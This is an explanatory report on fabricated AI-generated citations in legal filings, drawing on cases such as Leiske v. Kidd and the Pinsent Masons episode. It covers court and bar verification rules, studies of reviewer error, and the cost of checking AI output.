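In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over the advance payment of legal fees, the plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January 2026. Five days later the defendants pointed out that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day that he had used an AI tool to revise the text and had not verified the citations, and he filed a corrected version.

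Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, found that a lawyer correcting his brief had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis". The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* to support the claim that fiduciaries (people such as directors, who must act in a company's interest) almost always have financial stakes aligned with the company's. *Perconti* contains no such claim and concerns the use of corporate funds for someone's personal benefit. The lawyer nevertheless told the court that his authorities were real and supported his arguments.

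The correction made the brief harder to check because it removed the quotation marks from a false sentence. A word search of the opinion would have exposed the false quotation in seconds, but now there is no quoted text to search for. The case exists and its name matches the reference, so the sentence passes every automatic check, and only someone who reads *Perconti* will notice the problem.

A quotation that doesn't appear in its source is therefore a reason to doubt the whole sentence. The person correcting it should open the case, look for a passage that supports the point, and delete the point if there is none. Software that offers to turn such a quotation into a paraphrase would automate the Delaware mistake.

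The plaintiffs won the fee dispute in February. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 in November.

### What a free database cannot settle

American court opinions are in the public domain, but no free service has all of them. The federal courts' system charges by the page, and Liu and colleagues report that commercial services routinely bill up to $100 for a single search. CourtListener is free, but it could not find 2,854 (10%) of the 27,949 distinct citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected, mostly because those citations used Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering.

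If a checker treats every case it cannot find as invented, lawyers who cited real cases will be wrongly accused. The test texts included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. The lookup should therefore have three possible results: found, found under another name, and not found. Only a search of a fuller database can show that a case in the last group is invented, as the study of Ukrainian citations also found.

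GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 citations in other ways. For example, it couldn't find *Walters v. Benedict College* in CourtListener, but a web search turned up a federal court document that cited the case under the same Westlaw number. Such a mention is reasonable evidence for a decision from 2006, but weaker evidence for a recent citation, because courts now name invented cases when they punish the lawyers who cited them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that by 5 June 2026, Lexis had put warnings on 889 decisions that mention suspected hallucinations, and Westlaw had put them on 797.

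Paid databases have also treated fake cases as real. When the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached one of the fake opinions to his own in 2023, Westlaw and Lexis both added its full text and linked the citations inside it. They removed the text within days. Since then, both have sometimes linked an invented case to the real decision at the same reference, so a working link doesn't prove that the name and the reference match.

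Better access to opinions would not remove most of GPT-5's false alarms. GPT-5 flagged 33 of the citations missing from CourtListener, less than a tenth of its roughly 385 false alarms, although some of the others may concern quotations from the same missing cases. Better access would help more with checking pincites, because 19.9% of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, and for many cases only Westlaw and Lexis have the page numbers. No model can verify a pincite in a copy without page numbers, so these gaps may explain much of the low recall on pincites.

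CourtListener also has no information on whether a case is still good law. Someone without a subscription can usually confirm that *Harrow* exists and read the decision, but may have no practical way to learn that a higher court has overruled it. People who represent themselves are the least likely to have a subscription, and they file most of the hallucinated citations in Charlotin's database.

In Canada, the free public database CanLII covers courts in every province and is generally complete for decisions after 2001. An Ontario tribunal said in 2025 that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". An American judge can't assume that a litigant who has only free tools can check a case that easily.

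## Human review and the duties of the person who signs

Software can detect invented cases, but the person who signs a document is responsible for everything in it. Since 2024, courts and professional bodies have set out more precisely what that person must check. They are strictest about court filings. Lawyers have more freedom in how closely they check a contract or a memo, so they also have to weigh the cost of checking.

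### What American lawyers must verify

Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, lawyers may adjust how they check a tool's output to suit the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts need not read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts and comparing them with the summaries. For court papers, the opinion says lawyers should review the output, including the citations, before filing. The opinion is advisory, and binding rules come from the states and the courts.

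In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court set a stricter standard, holding that no filing should contain a citation the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified". In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 case quotations were false. The lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve his draft and other AI programs to look for errors, then filed the result without reading it. The court fined him $10,000 but refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because the opposing lawyers had not noticed the false quotations either.

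Florida's court rules impose a similar duty. Under the Florida Supreme Court's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, in force since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a filing, including a person without a lawyer, represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule replaces local orders that had created what the Florida Supreme Court (2026) called a "patchwork" of duties to disclose the use of AI and certify the results.

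Under a proposed Texas rule, anyone who signs a filing would represent that they have verified its accuracy, including that its "legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) gave 1 October as the expected start date, subject to a final order. *Commit or Abstain?*, written later that month, still describes the rule as a proposal.

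California's changes to its rules of professional conduct are also only proposals. LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) quotes a proposed comment under which a lawyer "must independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment" on any AI output used in representing a client. This would cover contracts as well as filings. The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page gives 12 January 2027 as the deadline for responses to the latest version. Carolino's *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (2026) describes a separate bill in the state legislature.

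The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, which covers six western states, now requires human review of every filing that uses AI (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). Connecticut's state judges require lawyers and people representing themselves to verify AI-generated evidence as well as citations (Law360, *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*).

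### Differences in the wording

The Florida and Texas rules seem to leave little room for an honest mistake about a citation. Under both, signers vouch for their arguments only to the best of their knowledge and belief, but the statement about citations has no such qualification. A lawyer who sincerely believed that a tool had checked the citations could therefore have made a false representation. Judges in both states can still decide whether to impose a penalty, and the Texas proposal requires any penalty to be proportionate.

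The rules also differ on misgrounding. The Texas proposal covers an invented holding but not a dispute about how to interpret a real one, so a lawyer who overstates a real holding might not violate it. Florida's phrase "accurately cited" could mean that the case supports the point, or only that its name and reference are right. The first version of California's proposal was clearer. According to the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lawyers would have to ensure that no authority they cite is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context".

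Checking the output is not enough for some kinds of work. The Florida Bar has proposed an advisory opinion that AI agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgement (Robert, 2026, *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*). An agent that negotiates a liability cap may commit the client before anyone has reviewed the wording.

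### The position in England and Wales

The leading English decision is *R (Ayinde) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which Judge Mullen quotes at length in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026). Under *Ayinde*, lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the government's legislation website, before using them in their work. This duty covers advice to clients as well as court papers, so it is broader than the American filing rules.

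The duty also applies to a lawyer who relies on research that someone else did with AI, just as it applies to one who relies on a trainee's research. Managing partners and heads of chambers must take practical steps to make sure everyone complies. If false material reaches a court, the judge can criticise the lawyer publicly, order the lawyer to pay costs, refer the matter to the regulator or, in serious cases, begin contempt proceedings.

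### An invented rule that passed two reviewers

Firms usually expect senior lawyers to catch a junior's mistakes. At Pinsent Masons, a large international firm, a partner and a senior associate approved a letter to the High Court that quoted a nonexistent insolvency rule. Mullen's judgment reconstructs what happened from emails and 59 pages of chat transcripts.

The firm had asked the court to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to someone else. On 20 March 2026 the judge asked what power he had to release the outgoing practitioner from liability in the liquidations. A junior solicitor put the question to the firm's AI program. Its answer cited rule 12.37(5) as expressly giving the power and included the rule's supposed wording. The real rule concerns who may apply for a transfer. The answer also included advice to check the text on the official website, but the solicitor apparently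 never did. The solicitor emailed the quotation to the senior associate without mentioning AI.

Most of the review took place in one afternoon, on 30 March:

- Shortly after noon, the junior solicitor sent the draft letter to both reviewers.
- At 1.10pm the partner replied that it looked "good to go". He had taken the quotation at face value.
- At 2.10pm the senior associate approved it after a cursory look, because the partner had already checked it.
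- At 2.27pm the junior solicitor asked the program again for the exact words. It repeated them but said it could not verify them.
- At 2.51pm the junior solicitor filed the letter. The quotation marks were gone, but the letter still presented the words as the text of the rule.

The judge found the error by looking up the rule. The senior associate had once searched for such a power without success, and she assumed her colleague had found what she had missed. Neither reviewer knew that the research came from AI.

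If three people each catch 70% of errors and their mistakes are independent, fewer than 3% of errors get past all three. At Pinsent Masons the mistakes were far from independent. Each person relied on a check that someone else was supposed to have done, so the two approvals helped less than one person opening the rule would have.

The firm already required staff to check AI output for accuracy, but this policy alone did not prevent the error. The application was also uncontested, so no opponent would look for mistakes.

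Pinsent Masons referred itself to the solicitors' regulator and agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs. Mullen accepted that the two senior lawyers had not meant to mislead him. He made no final findings about the junior solicitor, who had not given evidence.

Faulkner (2026), in *Pinsent's AI Slip-Up Prompts Warnings On Lawyer Oversight*, writes that the ruling punctured an "arrogance" among lawyers who thought only small firms and inexperienced practitioners had this problem. LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026) compares the Pinsent incident with a recent one at Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm. The two incidents show that having more reviewers gives little protection if nobody opens the source. They don't show how often large firms make such errors, and most of the American cases that Pfefferkorn examined came from small firms.

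### Trusted names, old templates and deadlines

Lawyers may also skip a check because they believe the software has done it. In August 2026, lawyers for a California homeowner told a Los Angeles court that they could not find cases cited in State Farm's filings. The insurer's own lawyers then found seven nonexistent cases across eight filings, according to the blogger Brinsa in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*. The lawyer responsible had used Irys, a product designed for legal work. She said she had believed it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself.

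Brinsa found that the product's current documentation describes a case search based on CourtListener and a separate citation check. The documentation doesn't establish which features the lawyer had, and the explanation is her own. But a lawyer who believes a tool checks citations can easily test this by giving it a few invented ones, such as *Harrow v. Pell Freight Co.*, and seeing whether it flags them.

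An AI tool's output still needs checking even when the tool is connected to a real legal database. *Commit or Abstain?* cites *Mercante v. Tarzia*, an October 2026 decision of a federal court in New York. The person who wrote the filings in that case admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

Reused work can carry errors into a new document. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Texas bankruptcy lawyer who blamed fabricated citations on a template he had reused without verifying. A template feels safe because someone has used it before, even though that person may not have checked it.

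Deadlines leave less time for the final check. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the local lawyer in a Delaware federal case said he had received a brief at the last minute. The judge found that he and two other lawyers had broken professional conduct rules, but fined only the other two. A firm can reduce this pressure by setting an earlier internal deadline, after which nobody may add a citation unless a second person opens the source.

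### What experiments show about people working with AI

Some of the best evidence on legal work with AI comes from a randomised trial of Vincent AI and o1-preview that Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues ran with law students. Each student completed six tasks and was randomly assigned one of the tools, or neither, for each task. Productivity, measured as the quality of the work per minute, rose significantly in most of the tasks, by about 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and 34% to 140% with o1-preview.

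These gains don't translate directly into time saved on a court filing. Quality per minute can rise even when a memo contains an invented case that would make it unusable in court. The participants were also students using tools from 2024.

In an earlier trial, Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Schwarcz gave 60 law students four tasks to complete with or without GPT-4. With GPT-4, the students finished about 12% to 32% faster, depending on the task, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently. Neither trial tested how many planted errors a reviewer would catch.

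In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell from 82% to about 46%.

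Adding reviewers also helps less than one might expect. In 1999, Raymond Panko planted errors in a spreadsheet and asked students to find them. Individuals found 63% and groups of three found 83%. If the three had missed errors independently, they would have found about 95% (1 − 0.37³).

Better tools may make reviewers less careful. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters assess job applications with AI advice of varying quality. Those who received better advice put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those who received weaker advice. If lawyers behave the same way, the number of errors that reach clients will fall by a smaller proportion than the model's error rate.

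These percentages may not apply to law because, unlike in the three settings, a lawyer can compare a citation with a definite source. A firm can measure its own reviewers by planting errors in copies of closed files. If they find 14 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is about 70%. With a tool that gets 5% of its statements wrong, about 1.5% of statements would still be wrong after review.

### When checking costs more than it saves

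The time saved depends mostly on how many statements the lawyer has to check. For a task that takes T minutes without AI, or A minutes with AI plus c minutes to check each of n claims:

> time saved = T − A − c × n

Suppose a memo takes 120 minutes to write unaided, or 20 minutes with AI plus three minutes to check each claim. With 20 claims, the lawyer saves 40 minutes. The lawyer breaks even at about 33 claims, and with 40 claims loses 20 minutes. If each check means reading a short opinion for ten minutes, the lawyer breaks even at only ten claims.

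Yuvaraj's argument that verification cancels the benefit of AI is therefore strongest for documents with many claims that each take a long time to check. A lawyer can reduce n by asking for a shorter answer or deleting citations that add nothing, and can reduce c by using software that displays the source passage beside each claim. If the software cuts the average check from three minutes to one, the break-even point rises to 100 claims.

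The main reply to Yuvaraj is that automatic checks can direct a lawyer's attention to the statements most likely to be wrong. *Commit or Abstain?* makes this case for inexpensive decision models but accepts that lawyers must still read what they cite. Suppose the 40-claim memo contains two errors, and a checker flags eight claims, which on average include 80% of the errors. The lawyer checks those eight and a random eight of the other 32. The whole task takes 68 minutes, 52 fewer than it would unaided.

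If the lawyer spots every error in the claims that were checked, an average of 0.3 errors remain in the 24 that were not. At $300 an hour, the 52 minutes saved are worth $260. Assuming the lawyer would have made no mistakes unaided, the shortcut is worthwhile only if a remaining error costs less than about $870 on average ($260 / 0.3). That may be true of an internal memo on routine points, but it is plainly false for a liability cap that could cost the client $2.8 million.

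*Noland* rules out the shortcut for citations in court filings, regardless of the arithmetic. Automatic checks can still help the lawyer decide which cases to read first and most carefully. They can also save the lawyer from reading a case cited for a point the brief doesn't need.

Skipping the check can also cost other people money. In the Texas bankruptcy case, the opposing side's lawyers and paralegals billed $29,877 for 44.6 hours of work, and the judge ordered the lawyer and his clients to pay it. That time would cover 892 checks at three minutes each.

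Clients who pay by the hour should receive much of any saving from AI. The New York State Bar Association has told lawyers not to bill for time that AI saved them or for time spent learning a new tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. But Formal Opinion 512 lets lawyers charge for the time they spend reviewing a draft, so these clients usually pay for the checking.

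### What to check in full and what to sample

A sensible review plan depends on what an error would cost and whether a court rule applies.

| Material | How much to check | How |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, quotations and statements of law in a court filing | All of them | Open each source and read the relevant part in context |
| Contract clauses that could cause a large loss, such as liability caps | All of them | Read the whole clause and every defined term in it |
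| Important clauses that the model reports as absent | All of them | Search the contract again, preferably without seeing the model's answer |
| New wording in a draft contract | All of it | Compare it with the agreed terms in both directions |
| Routine facts across many contracts, such as notice addresses | Every flagged item and a random sample of the rest | Compare each item with the contract |

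Reviewing only a sample of the tool's output is reasonable only after the firm has tested the tool on similar documents, as in Formal Opinion 512's example. The sample has to be random, because a reviewer who picks the items will tend to choose the easy ones. If the reviewer finds an error in the sample, they should check every item of that type, since the tool can repeat the same mistake across hundreds of contracts.

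It also seems wise to read the source before the model's account of it. The radiologists saw the suggestion first, and many followed it. This isn't necessary for every routine fact, but for a liability cap it takes only a few minutes.

### What to record

For each authority, the file should record the source the reviewer opened, the page or paragraph, the reviewer's name and the date. It should also name the AI tool and identify the passages it produced. At Pinsent Masons, both reviewers would have learned what they needed to know from a note reading "from AI, rule not yet checked", but not from a signature that meant only "I have looked at this".

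Some of these records may reach an opponent. UIC Law Library reports that a federal magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered a party to hand over the prompts its expert witness had used to prepare her report, although the order was on hold in July 2026 while the party objected. Lawyers' prompts often have stronger protection than an expert's, but a firm should still decide what to keep before a dispute begins, because deleting records after one starts can be much worse than disclosing them.

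### Correcting an error in a court filing

The first response to an error often determines how serious it becomes. When the judge asked Pinsent Masons for the source of its quotation, the firm sent a second letter that the junior solicitor had drafted with AI. The letter described the false text as a summary of several real provisions, which was untrue on the evidence. Mullen wrote that if the firm had given the true reason and apologised properly, he might have done no more than make sure it covered its clients' costs.

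The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* describes a lawyer whose conduct was even worse, because more than half of the fabricated cases in that dispute appeared in papers filed after the other side pointed out the problem.

A lawyer who learns of an error in a filing should take these steps:

1. Stop using the disputed material and tell the supervising lawyer.
2. Find out what happened from the drafts and chat records, and from the person who did the work.
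3. Open every authority in the filing, and in any related filing that used the same tool or template.
4. Tell the client, the court and the other side promptly. The ABA's model rules require a lawyer to correct a false statement of material law that the lawyer has made to a court.
5. Withdraw each point that has no real support, and offer to pay the costs that the error caused.

Someone other than the author should check the correction. The junior solicitor at Pinsent Masons removed the quotation marks but kept the invented words, much as the lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd* did in his corrected brief.

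### Correcting an error in a signed contract

A lawyer who finds an invented cap in a signed contract should first tell the client, who decides what to do next. Because the client might have a claim against the firm, the lawyer may have a conflict of interest and the client may need independent advice. The firm should also notify its insurer promptly, since late notice can put the firm's cover at risk.

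The simplest remedy is a short amendment that both sides sign. It is easiest to get before the clause matters, when neither side knows who would benefit. Once the data has leaked, removing the cap would cost the supplier $2.8 million. The customer's lawyer should preserve the term sheet, emails and earlier drafts from the start, in case the supplier refuses to sign.

Sometimes the lawyer whose client benefits from a mistake is the one who discovers it. A 1986 ABA opinion concluded that a lawyer who notices that a contract's final text accidentally omits an agreed term should tell the other side's lawyer, and need not ask the client for permission first. The same reasoning would apply if a model had dropped an agreed carve-out, but not if the parties had never discussed the subject.
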